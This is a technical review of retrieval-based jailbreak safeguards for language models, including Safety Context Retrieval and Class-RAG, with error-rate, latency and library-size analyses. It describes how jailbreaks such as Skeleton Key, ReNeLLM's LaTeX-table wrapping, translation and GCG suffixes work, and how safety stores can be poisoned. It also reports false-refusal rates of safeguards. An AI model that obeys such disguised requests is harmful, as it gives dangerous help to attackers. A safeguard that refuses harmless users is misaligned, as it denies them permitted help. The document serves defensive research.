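# How retrieval-based safeguards for language models scale, what they cost and how they can be attacked

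## What a retrieval-based safeguard is

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon. But people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to word a request so that a model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. For example, they wrap the request in a role-play story, translate it into a less common language, or write its characters in reverse order. Developers can retrain the model on each new jailbreak, but retraining takes time, and other jailbreaks appear in the meantime.

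A retrieval-based safeguard is a safety layer that searches a stored collection for the entries closest to each incoming request. It uses those entries either to decide whether the model should answer or to steer the answer. The entries may be known attacks, sample refusals, labelled prompts or written rules. Researchers call the collection a library, a codebook, a knowledge base or a memory, and this report uses "safety store" for all of these. The protected model is the one that answers users. Some designs add a separate guard model, which judges whether a request or an answer is allowable.

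### From request to answer

Suppose a user types "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless programming question used as an example in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In the simplest design, the safeguard uses an embedding model to turn the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The same model has already embedded every entry in the safety store. The safeguard compares the question's embedding with the stored ones and retrieves the k closest entries, called the "top-k". Xiang and colleagues set k to five.

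The safeguard then either passes the request to the protected model or returns a refusal to the user. Designs differ most at this step. In those that filter the input, the protected model never receives a refused request. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes much the same sequence and adds that the operator keeps the safeguard current by embedding newly discovered attacks and storing them in the database, which requires no retraining.

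A top-k search always returns something. If the store holds only attacks, the five entries nearest to the Python question are all attacks. Even the nearest may be very far from the question, so the safeguard needs a measure of closeness.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

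Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the request is (3, 4), and the store holds attack A at (4, 3) and attack B at (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5.

- Request and A: (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Request and B: (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 15/25 = 0.60

A is the closer entry, and a top-1 search returns it.

If A moves to (8, 6), twice as far from the origin in the same direction, its cosine with the request is still 0.96, but its straight-line distance from the request grows from 1.4 to 5.4. B's distance is 4.5, so B is now nearer by that measure. The choice of measure can matter in practice. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) used a vector database as a jailbreak detector in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, and straight-line distance did so badly that they left out its results.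 Many systems scale every embedding to length one, in which case the two measures give the same ranking.

Similarity scores are not directly comparable between papers. For example, *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1, which turns B's 0.60 into 0.80.

### Three uses for the retrieved entries

The plainest use is a threshold: refuse if the best match is close enough. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a store of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and gave each request x the score

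s(x) = the highest cosine similarity between x and any stored prompt

Their filter blocks the request when s(x) reaches a threshold τ, and small changes in τ can have large effects. On English prompts from the same public dataset as the codebook, the filter caught 27.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.790. At 0.725, it caught 78.0% and wrongly flagged 28.4%. This was a fairly easy test, since the attacks resembled those in the store.

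Commercial services use similarity search too. Microsoft's *Custom categories (rapid)* lets an operator describe an "incident" and add sample texts or images, with no training step. The service then finds similar content using embedding search and a lightweight classifier, whereas an ordinary blocklist matches only exact text.

Retrieved entries can also be put in the protected model's own prompt, as examples of how to respond. There is then no separate verdict, and the protected model itself writes the answer or the refusal. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) inserts harmful requests together with safe replies to them. *RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) inserts a worked example. It stores jailbreak templates, meaning the wrapping without the harmful question. It finds the template closest to the request,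 puts a random question into it, and shows the protected model how to separate the question from the wrapping. The model then has to do the same with the real request, stating the bare question before it answers or refuses.

On a small open model, Vicuna-1.5-7B, 26% of attacks succeeded against RePD, compared with 92% against a standing reminder to behave responsibly. RePD wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests on that model. This probably understates the rate in real use, because the test set was 200 harmless questions generated by ChatGPT-4, and the harmless requests most likely to be refused are the ones that resemble attacks.

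The remaining use is to have a guard model read the retrieved entries alongside the request and classify the request. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early version, adds the five most similar stored jailbreaks to the classifier's prompt as examples. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) retrieves safe examples as well as unsafe ones.

Xiang and colleagues combine a guard with a threshold. A language model first summarises the strategy behind the request, and the search compares this summary with summaries of known attacks. For the Python question, the summary describes a direct, neutral technical query. If any stored summary is similar enough, the five closest go to a judging model along with the jailbreaks they came from. Otherwise, the request is classified directly, without examples. Xiang and colleagues add the judging step because a harmless request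 can closely match a known attack. For example, a novelist may ask for role-play in much the same words as an attacker. In their tests, this design let through 5.7% of reworded attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless queries. The *Rapid Response* version with retrieved examples let through 80.3% and wrongly flagged 1.9%. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, so the size of the gap deserves some caution.

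Entries can be rules instead of examples, as in Liu and colleagues' *SafeHarbor* (2026), where the rules have exemptions. One harmless request contained "SSH" and "backup", words often associated with attacks on computer systems. The system let the request through after the search found an exemption for making a backup copy and another component gave the request a low harm score.

### How this differs from ordinary retrieval

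Many chatbots already use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. A retrieval-based safeguard uses largely the same components (an embedding model, a store and a top-k search), but it looks up precedents or rules for deciding whether and how to answer, rather than facts for the answer. This is true even when the entries go into the protected model's prompt, since an entry such as a sample refusal guides how the model responds without adding facts about the user's topic.

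A poor match in ordinary RAG may produce a wrong or irrelevant answer, while in a safeguard it may produce a refusal. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I don't like the black color". The search may return a racist sentence that shares most of those words, and its "unsafe" label can then mislead the classifier.

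Operators accept such risks mainly because they can repair the safeguard quickly. Once someone notices a new attack, operators can add an entry without changing any model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Chen, Shen and colleagues, who work at Meta, say that a change to their library takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. An operator can also read an entry and delete it if it causes trouble, which nobody can do with a single lesson inside a trained model.

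### Two error rates

Two rates describe how well a safeguard performs:

- Attack success rate (ASR) = harmful requests that get through / all harmful requests in the test
- False refusal rate (FRR) = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests in the test

A system can get a perfect ASR of 0% by refusing everything, or a perfect FRR of 0% by refusing nothing. Choi and colleagues report results close to both extremes. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that operate software tools, with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. They disguised the requests with an attack called FlipAttack, which alters text at the character level. TrustAgent is a defence that inserts a written safety constitution into the agent's planning. MEMBRANE is a guard whose store pairs each set of blocking conditions with similar requests that the guard should allow.

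| | Harmful tasks let through (of 176) | Harmless tasks refused (of 176) | ASR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 176 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| TrustAgent | 0 | 142 | 0% | 80.7% |
| MEMBRANE | about 2 | about 22 | 0.9% | 12.3% |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. MEMBRANE's are averages over three runs.)

By ASR alone TrustAgent is the best of the three, and it refuses four out of five legitimate tasks. By FRR alone the best choice is no safeguard. Choi and colleagues therefore also report a combined score, F1, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests admitted:

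F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

The harmonic mean stays low if either share is low. The unguarded agent scores 0, TrustAgent 32.4 and MEMBRANE 93.0 out of 100.

Even F1 gives the two kinds of error equal weight, and real traffic may contain very few attacks. If one request in a thousand were harmful, an FRR of 12.3% would mean about 123 wrongful refusals for each attack. The FRR should be lower on ordinary traffic, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are deliberately similar to its harmful ones, but operators still care about small differences in FRR because harmless requests can far outnumber attacks.

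Papers also define "success" differently. In Choi and colleagues' AgentHarm test, an attack succeeds whenever the system does not refuse a harmful task. Alanova and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the output is harmful. After filtering, they calculate ASR only over the prompts that passed the filter. In one test with prompts machine-translated into Russian, the filter cut successful attacks on the Qwen3-4B model from 214 to 5, yet the reported ASR rose from 42.8% to 62.5% because so few prompts passed. They note that the absolute count is more informative here.

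### The time limit

A safeguard may also be accurate and too slow. Latency is the time from receiving a request to finishing the step being measured, and Guo and colleagues state the condition that a real-time safeguard has to meet:

search time + decision time ≤ limit

Search time depends on the size of the store and the search method, while decision time depends on what happens to the retrieved entries. Applying a threshold takes one comparison of two numbers, but running a guard model takes a full pass through a neural network, and each extra example makes its input longer. Adding examples to the protected model's prompt also lengthens that model's input, so the user waits longer for the answer itself. In Xiang and colleagues' design, a language model must also write the summary before the search can begin.

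### Three sources of pressure

A safeguard that works in a small test may struggle once the store gets larger, traffic increases, or people set out to defeat it.

An exact search compares the request with every entry, so it takes longer as the store grows. Approximate methods save time by giving up some accuracy. Growth can also raise the number of wrongful refusals. Alanova and colleagues score a request by its best match anywhere in the codebook, so a new entry can raise the score but never lower it. With τ fixed, adding entries can therefore only turn answers into refusals. In their test on English prompts, which evidently used a looser threshold than the two above, going from a quarter of the codebook to all of it raised the share of attacks caught from 94.8% to 98.1% and the share of harmless prompts flagged from 63.2% to 80.1%. If a store also holds harmless examples or exemptions,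 some new entries can instead turn refusals into answers.

The time limit is harder to meet when there are more requests. The safeguard has to check every request, including the harmless majority, and requests that arrive at the same time share the same hardware. A check that is fast enough for one user may therefore create a queue when hundreds of people send requests at once.

An attacker can try to word a request so that it lands far from every stored attack. Coverage can be poor even when nobody tries to evade the safeguard. On a varied public dataset of unsafe prompts that nobody had tuned against the codebook, Alanova and colleagues' filter caught between 3.3% and 6.4%, depending on the language and the translation, with false alarms limited to 1%. An attacker may also plant or alter entries in the store, which is known as poisoning. A false entry can help attacks get through, or make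 the safeguard refuse ordinary requests on some topic until someone finds and deletes the entry.

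## Safety Context Retrieval: refusal examples added to the model's prompt

Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), which Chen and colleagues introduced in May 2025, stores harmful requests paired with refusals, one of the simplest kinds of entry for a safety store. It adds the pairs closest to the user's request to the protected model's prompt and leaves the decision to refuse to that model. SCR therefore needs no guard model or similarity threshold, but the protected model may not follow the examples.

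### Fixed examples and unfamiliar attacks

SCR builds on in-context defence (ICD), a technique from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). ICD puts the same few examples of refusals in front of every request. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, so these examples make another refusal more likely. Zeming Wei and Yisen Wang worked on both methods.

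Chen and colleagues found that fixed examples help only a little against an unfamiliar attack. They tested Skeleton Key, a jailbreak in which the user claims that the model is running in a secure research environment and tells it to answer everything, with the word "Warning" in front of anything sensitive. On three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), an average of 53.4% of these attacks succeeded without a defence and 40.6% with ICD's generic refusals. They then gave ICD refusals of ReNeLLM, a different jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside a task such as improving code or filling in a table. With these examples, 42.5% of the Skeleton Key attacks succeeded, so they worked no better than the generic refusals.

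Examples that match the attack work much better. In the same preliminary study, four of them brought the average ASR below 10%. An operator can't put examples of every known attack into every prompt, so SCR searches for the ones to include.

### Building and searching the store

The method has three steps:

1. The operator fills the store with plain harmful requests and a refusal for each. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 of them from WildJailbreak, a public dataset.
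2. When someone identifies a new attack, the operator applies it to a batch of harmful requests and stores each disguised request with a refusal. The experiments used 100 for each attack.
3. For every user request, SCR embeds the text, compares it with all the stored requests, and copies the closest ones (up to four) into the prompt together with their refusals.

Step 2 could go wrong if a model had to write the refusals after reading the disguised requests, since it might comply with them. Chen and colleagues avoid this by storing

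new entry = [a(p), F(p)]

where p is a harmful request, a(p) is the same request in the attack's disguise, and F(p) is a safe model's reply to the plain version. Most aligned models refuse plain harmful requests, so software can produce these entries with only light checking by a person. (Light checking also makes it easier for bad entries to get in.) The operator does have to be able to apply the attack to other requests. That is easy when the attack is a fixed template, and probably harder when it is a one-off piece of persuasion.

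Step 3 applies to harmless requests too. Every entry in the store contains a refusal, so even a request for a bread recipe adds refusals to the prompt. The text around them opens with "Your task is to provide information and assistance in a safe and ethical manner". It then introduces the refusals as "examples of what you should not do". This label is odd because, taken literally, it means the model should not refuse. Chen and colleagues report no tests of other wordings.

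### Whether the search finds the right attack

Entries about a new attack help only if the search can find them in the store. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the store, from 500 to 50,000 entries, and the number of entries about the attack. They then checked whether the four entries the search returned belonged to the same attack as the request.

For ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, accuracy came close to 100% once the store held 8 to 16 matching entries. Sixteen entries are about one in every 3,000 entries in the largest store. This is good evidence that an operator can quickly extend a store to cover a new template attack from a few examples.

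This search is also fairly easy. The published ReNeLLM example is a request to improve a LaTeX table by adding detail to its "description" column, and the stored examples shown with it open with the same sentence. This table text makes up most of each prompt, so two such prompts probably score as similar whatever harmful topic they contain.

The remaining attack in the test translated harmful requests into Marathi, an Indian language. The translated prompts have no shared wrapping, and retrieval accuracy was lower. Chen and colleagues point out that the starting store already contained some multilingual prompts, so a retrieved entry that counts as a miss may still be a suitable example. That is plausible, but it also makes the translation results weaker evidence of how well the search works.

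### Results against attacks

The main tests used the same three models. A classifier from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, labeled each answer as harmful or not. The baselines were ICD and Self-Reminder, which adds a standing instruction to behave responsibly. Chen and colleagues treat the top three attacks in the table as new, so SCR had 100 stored examples of each. For the other four attacks, they describe only the starting store of plain harmful requests.

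| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | ICD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| GCG-T (adds a computed string of odd characters) | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ICA (adds 50 examples of harmful answers) | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request repeatedly) | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
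| TAP (as PAIR, but explores several rewrites at once) | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |

(ASR, averaged over the three models.)

SCR has the lowest average in every row. Its proportional reduction is largest for translation and GCG-T, although translation rarely succeeded in the first place. GCG-T adds a suffix but leaves the harmful request in plain words, so a stored request on the same topic should still match it closely.

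PAIR is the hardest attack for SCR to stop because the attacking model writes a different cover story for each request, which leaves no common template for the search to find. Most of SCR's advantage over ICD on PAIR comes from Llama, where 9.8% of attacks succeeded against SCR and 22.2% against ICD. On Qwen, 19.2% succeeded against SCR and 20.2% against ICD, so choosing examples by search barely helped.

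SCR protected Qwen much less than Llama against Skeleton Key. With 100 examples of this attack in the store, 32.6% of the attacks on Qwen succeeded, compared with 42.9% without a defence. On Llama, SCR reduced the rate from 52.0% to 10.2%. The search had found Skeleton Key entries almost perfectly in the earlier test, so it most likely added the right refusals to Qwen's prompt, but Qwen often complied anyway. A filter with a threshold could have blocked a request based on the same match.

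Adding examples didn't steadily lower the attack success rate on Qwen either. Skeleton Key attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time with two examples, 43.9% with three (slightly more than without any defence) and 32.6% with four. Averaged over all three models and both Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the attack success rate did fall with each added example, from 18.5% to 17.6% to 16.2%.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) reports a similar result. Its full system stores rules about attack methods, uses the matching rules to decide whether to refuse, and then instructs the protected model accordingly. When Hu and Hooi removed that decision and inserted the rules only as reminders, the attack success rate rose substantially on versions of both Qwen and Llama.

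Models also vary a lot in how far they follow examples. *Dynamic Guided and Domain Applicable Safeguards for Enhanced Security* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested fixed ICD examples against DeepInception, a jailbreak built from nested stories. ICD reduced the jailbreak's success rate from 81.3% to 0% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 87.5% to 68.8% on Vicuna-13B, an older open model. SCR might therefore do better on a large commercial model, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

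### How far to trust the comparison

SCR did much better than the baselines on the new attacks because only SCR had examples of them. The results are good evidence that matched examples help, but weaker evidence that the search does, because a fixed prompt with four examples of Skeleton Key might do just as well against Skeleton Key. The search becomes necessary when an operator has to cover more attacks than fit in one prompt, which is the situation SCR is meant for. Chen and colleagues also claim that SCR outperforms *Rapid Response*, on the grounds that it covers common attacks as well as new ones, but they report no results comparing the two.

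The study also only simulated new attacks, using three that were already public. For each attack, the examples and the test prompts came from the same source, whereas a real attacker can change the template once it stops working. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts, but no test included an attacker who knew what the store contained and looked for wordings that the search would miss.

Two of the published tables give different success rates for ReNeLLM attacks against SCR. The rates are 15% on Qwen and 14% on Mistral in the main results, but 21% and 15% with four examples in the comparison of two, three and four examples. Chen and colleagues ran the models in a deterministic mode for reproducibility, so random variation should not be the reason. Nor did they copy the three-example results into the main table, since those match for Qwen (15%) but not for Mistral (12%). With the higher figures,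 the ReNeLLM average would be 12.0% instead of 9.7%, still well below ICD's 20.3%. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, but differences of a few points between these systems probably mean little.

### Harmless requests

Chen and colleagues tested SCR on three standard benchmarks and say it does not harm ordinary performance. Average scores rose from 64.4 to 68.0 on HumanEval (programming), fell from 70.3 to 69.1 on GSM8K (school mathematics), and stayed at 63.3 on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions).

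The overall programming score averages opposite changes. Llama fell from 61.6 to 57.3 and Qwen rose from 67.1 to 78.7, while Mistral had no usable score. Examples of refusals presumably don't make a model better at programming, so Qwen's gain probably comes from the benchmark's sensitivity to prompt wording. Llama and Qwen both lost two to three points on mathematics. None of these results suggests serious damage to the models' abilities in programming or mathematics.

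These benchmarks contain few harmless requests that resemble attacks, and Chen and colleagues did not measure FRR. Luo and colleagues' tests of fixed ICD examples show how much a standard benchmark can miss. On GPT-4o-mini, ICD barely changed helpfulness on general questions (from 5.00 to 4.91 out of 5) and raised accuracy on chemistry and biology exam questions from 47.5% to 53.5%. But on questions about how to make 60 non-hazardous substances, helpfulness fell from 4.80 to 1.62. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, but these factors are unlikely to account for such a large drop.

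ICD did much better in other tests. *SoK* (2026), which compares many defences, includes results on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The model refused 8.0% of these prompts with no defence, 7.2% with ICD and 22.0% with Self-Reminder. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) may explain the difference. It found that over-refusal depends on the model as well as the defence, and that defences based on examples usually balance safety and usefulness better than rule-based checks.

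SCR's effect is hard to predict from this, because ICD adds the same refusals to every prompt, while SCR adds those closest to the request. For a harmless chemistry question, these could be refusals of dangerous chemistry questions, and the model may copy them more readily because they look relevant. The ReNeLLM entries could cause a similar problem when a student pastes in a half-empty LaTeX table and asks for more detail in the description column. The request would match the stored attacks almost word for word, so SCR would add up to four refusals to the prompt. A capable model might recognize that the table is harmless, but only a test on such requests would show whether it does.

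### Time and memory

The claim that SCR's overhead is "negligible" is hard to square with the measurements. Chen and colleagues timed a run on MMLU questions, using A100 graphics processors:

| | No defence | SCR, 2 examples | SCR, 3 examples | SCR, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (seconds) | 0 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Generation (seconds) | 48.9 | 61.2 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| Total (seconds) | 48.9 | 74.1 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
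| GPU memory (GB) | 30.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

With four examples, the run takes 32.5 seconds longer, an increase of two-thirds, and memory use nearly doubles. Retrieval adds 13.3 seconds, and slower generation adds the other 19.2 because the protected model has to process a longer prompt. When Chen and colleagues describe the overhead as manageable, they emphasise the retrieval time and leave out the larger delay from generation. They do accept in their limitations that the overhead could matter in deployments with very high traffic.

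Retrieval time hardly depends on how many examples the search returns, because SCR always has to embed the request and compare it with the whole store. Embedding is probably the slower step, because the embedding model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly as many as the models it helps protect. It needs about 7 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word), so even a ten-token request takes about 70 billion. If an embedding has 4,000 numbers, comparing the request with 50,000 stored examples takes only 50,000 × 4,000 = 200 million. By this rough estimate, the store could grow to about 350 times that size before the comparisons took as many multiplications as the embedding. The published timings don't vary the size of the store, so they can't confirm this estimate.

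The embedding model's size also explains the memory figures, since it takes up 29.0 GB. Several protected models could share one copy, and 29 GB would matter less next to a much larger protected model. A smaller embedding model would need less memory and compute, but it might find the right examples less often.

Adding two examples and the text around them increases generation time by 12.3 seconds, and each further example adds three to four seconds. This added generation time doesn't depend on the size of the store, because SCR never inserts more than four entries. The slowdown might be proportionally smaller in ordinary conversation, where answers are longer than in a multiple-choice test and writing them takes up more of the total time.

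These totals can't be turned into a delay per request, because Chen and colleagues don't give the number of questions in the run or name the protected model they timed. Dividing the total by the number of questions would also give only an average processing time, and a single user's wait could be longer because vLLM, the software they used, can process many requests at once.

### Later tests

No later study seems to have run SCR itself. Chen and colleagues presented it as a poster at an ICML 2025 workshop and promised to release the code on publication. Later comparisons tend to use ICD instead, as *SoK* does. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) also uses ICD as a baseline in its tests of a single safety example against attacks that fill the prompt with harmful examples. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method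 with a similar name but no store of examples. A guard analyses each request, then either blocks it or puts a risk report into the protected model's prompt.

Hu and Hooi's rule store is more similar to SCR, but it addresses some of the problems above. It adds at most two rules to the protected model's prompt, and none if it detects no sign of a jailbreak, so most harmless requests should reach the model without added warnings. Each rule describes a type of disguise, so one rule can cover many prompts, and the store keeps at most four rules for each type. The system writes new rules when it classifies an attack as successful, without waiting for a report. However, it makes about three model calls per request, and its latency is 1.43 times that of a single call.

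Hu and Hooi's success rates are not comparable with SCR's because the two studies used different judges and different harmful requests. Hu and Hooi's defense cut ReNeLLM's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 27.0% to 1.1%, which is lower than SCR's 15% or 21%. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, the same attack succeeded 61% of the time on a similar Qwen model with no defense.

There is also some evidence that the text around the examples matters. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added example exchanges to two kinds of safety prompt. One kind gives the model a role, such as a safe and helpful assistant, and the other gives it the task of producing safe responses. Examples raised the safety rate of role prompts by 2.0% on average and lowered that of task prompts by 6.6%, with a worst case of 21.2%. Wang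 and colleagues suggest that examples draw attention away from the task instruction, whose share of the model's attention falls roughly as

instruction length / (instruction length + length of examples)

By this formula, a 50-word instruction followed by 450 words of examples would get about a tenth of the attention. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so this is only a rough guide.

SCR's prompt opens with "Your task is" and reads much more like a task prompt than a role prompt. The retrieved examples clearly helped overall in Chen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they matched the attack so closely. Still, a role prompt might make the same examples more effective, and trying one would require no change to the store or the search.

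## Class-RAG: a content classifier that consults labelled examples

Class-RAG gives its retrieved examples to a separate guard model instead of the protected model, and its store holds both harmful and harmless examples. Chen and colleagues at Meta (a different group from the one behind SCR) published it in October 2024 and revised the paper that December. They found that performance improved as they added examples, and concluded that enlarging the store is a cheap way to improve moderation. The paper was early in proposing that a bigger safety store gives better protection.

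Class-RAG checks image-generator prompts for content such as sexual material, violence, hate and self-harm. Its test data are image prompts and photo captions, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks aimed at a chatbot.

### From prompt to verdict

Class-RAG handles each prompt in four steps:

1. An embedding model called DRAGON RoBERTa, which is fairly small and built for general search, turns the prompt into an embedding.
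2. Faiss, a software package for similarity search, finds the two nearest entries in a library of safe prompts and the two nearest in a library of unsafe prompts, by straight-line distance.
3. The system puts the user's prompt and the four entries into the input of the guard model, a version of Llama-3-8B that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for this task.
4. The guard outputs one token, "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" serves as the prompt's score.

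Each entry consists of a prompt, its label, its embedding and a short explanation of the label, which the larger Llama-3-70B wrote.

Searching the two libraries separately ensures that the guard always gets examples of both labels. In a single library, the more common label could fill all four places just because it has more entries. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that decides the label by a vote among retrieved cases, and it recommends balancing the number of cases per label for the same reason. However, if the search always takes two entries from each library, some of them may have little to do with the prompt.

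In training, the guard learned to write its verdict, then cite the examples it relied on, then give its reasoning. In use, the system stops after the verdict, which is a single token. This saves time because a language model can process its whole input at once but has to write its output one token at a time. In the usual chain-of-thought order, a model reasons before it answers. Here the verdict comes first, so it can't benefit from written reasoning. The operator doesn't get any written reasoning either, but can still look at the four retrieved entries.

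### Keeping the library small

The training data came from CoPro, a set of image prompts that a language model wrote around a list of unsafe concepts, according to *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025). CoPro has 61,128 training prompts, both safe and unsafe. Chen and colleagues used K-means clustering to choose which to store. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. For each concept, they made seven clusters of safe prompts and seven of unsafe prompts, and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster. This left 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries, a total of 7,050, about one in nine of the training prompts.

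Clustering shortens the search and removes near-duplicates, which would otherwise waste one of the two places for each label. *Case as Judge* also advises operators to keep cases distinct in meaning. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the clustered library with one holding all 61,128 prompts, so it is unclear how much clustering reduces accuracy.

Clustering can also remove the entries an operator most needs. When Chen and colleagues built a further library from other datasets, they asked for 1,000 clusters and discarded any with fewer than two members. This left 991 safe and 700 unsafe entries, so the rule apparently removed about 300 unsafe prompts that resembled nothing else. Some of these were probably noise, but the rule would also discard the first recorded example of a new kind of attack, so an operator would have to add such examples by hand.

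Clustering also does not correct bad labels. In one published training example, the retrieved unsafe entries include a sentence about a surgeon's "steady hand" guiding a scalpel, with an explanation that it might trigger self-harm. The retrieved safe entries include almost the same sentence, but with "confident hand". Another stored entry, about an old man telling stories of his youth, is labelled "unsafe" and has an error message instead of an explanation.

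### Area under the precision-recall curve

Chen and colleagues measure performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines two quantities:

- Precision = unsafe prompts flagged / all prompts flagged
- Recall = unsafe prompts flagged / all unsafe prompts

Recall equals 1 − ASR if an attack counts as successful whenever the filter lets it through. Lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every threshold.

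Suppose that a classifier scores four prompts and that, from the highest score to the lowest, they are unsafe, safe, unsafe and safe. Flagging only the top prompt catches half of the unsafe ones with a precision of 1. Catching both means flagging three prompts, two of them correctly, so precision falls to 2/3. A common way to calculate the area weights each precision by the recall gained:

AUPRC = ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 0.83

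A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the share of unsafe prompts in the test set, so the same score can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

AUPRC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the ASR or FRR at the threshold an operator would use. It also depends on how common unsafe prompts are, because the same filter has lower precision when they are rarer.

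### Adapting to unfamiliar prompts

Class-RAG and a Llama-3-8B classifier that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without retrieval both scored 1.000 on CoPro's own test set. Both also scored 1.000 on a harder set of 19,652 prompts, which the first version of the Class-RAG paper describes as generated from unseen starting inputs. Retrieval therefore could not improve the score on ordinary CoPro text. Perfect scores on data with labels like the surgeon's suggest that the classifiers learned the patterns of the model that wrote CoPro, perhaps more than they learned what is harmful.

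I2P++ is a better test of unfamiliar data. *Latent Guard* (2024) introduced this dataset, which combines unsafe image prompts from an existing collection, I2P, with captions of ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset. I2P has about 4,700 prompts and I2P++ has 29,717, so about 16% of I2P++ is unsafe and a random ranking would score about 0.16. Chen and colleagues also used Unsafe Diffusion, a smaller set with 1,008 test prompts. To adapt Class-RAG without retraining it, they set aside 30% of each dataset and clustered those prompts into 1,691 new entries.

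| Classifier | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B without retrieval | 0.165 | 0.867 |
| WPIE (a small moderation model) | 0.361 | 0.949 |
| Class-RAG, no examples in the prompt | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| Class-RAG, original library | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| Class-RAG, original library and 1,691 new entries | 0.791 | 0.985 |

(AUPRC on unaltered prompts.)

With the original library, Class-RAG ranked I2P++ prompts only slightly better than chance. Adding the new entries raised its score to 0.791 with no further training. This large gain is good evidence that an operator can adapt this kind of guard to a new source of prompts.

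The original library was also worse than no library. Removing all examples from the prompt raised the I2P++ score from 0.229 to 0.377 and the Unsafe Diffusion score from 0.917 to 0.959. Presumably, the nearest CoPro entries were too different from these prompts to help but still influenced the guard's classifications. Part of the I2P++ improvement from 0.229 to 0.791 therefore comes from offsetting the drop caused by the original library. The full library roughly doubles the I2P++ score obtained without examples, whereas Chen and colleagues report a gain of 245%, measured from 0.229.

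I2P++ also suits retrieval unusually well. Every safe prompt is a COCO photo caption and every unsafe one comes from I2P, so the guard can do well by recognising which collection a prompt resembles. An operator's harmless and harmful requests would rarely differ so clearly in style. COCO has about five captions for each photograph, and unless the split kept these together, many test captions had another description of the same picture among the prompts used to build the library.

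### The library-size experiment

To test the effect of size, Chen and colleagues reclustered the 1,691 new entries into sets of 850, 425 and 212. They added each set to the original 7,050 entries, and each search still returned two safe and two unsafe examples.

| New entries | Whole library | I2P++, unaltered | I2P++, average | Unsafe Diffusion, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,050 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
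| 212 | 7,262 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 7,475 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 7,900 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 8,741 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

(AUPRC. The averages cover the unaltered prompts and eight distorted versions of them.)

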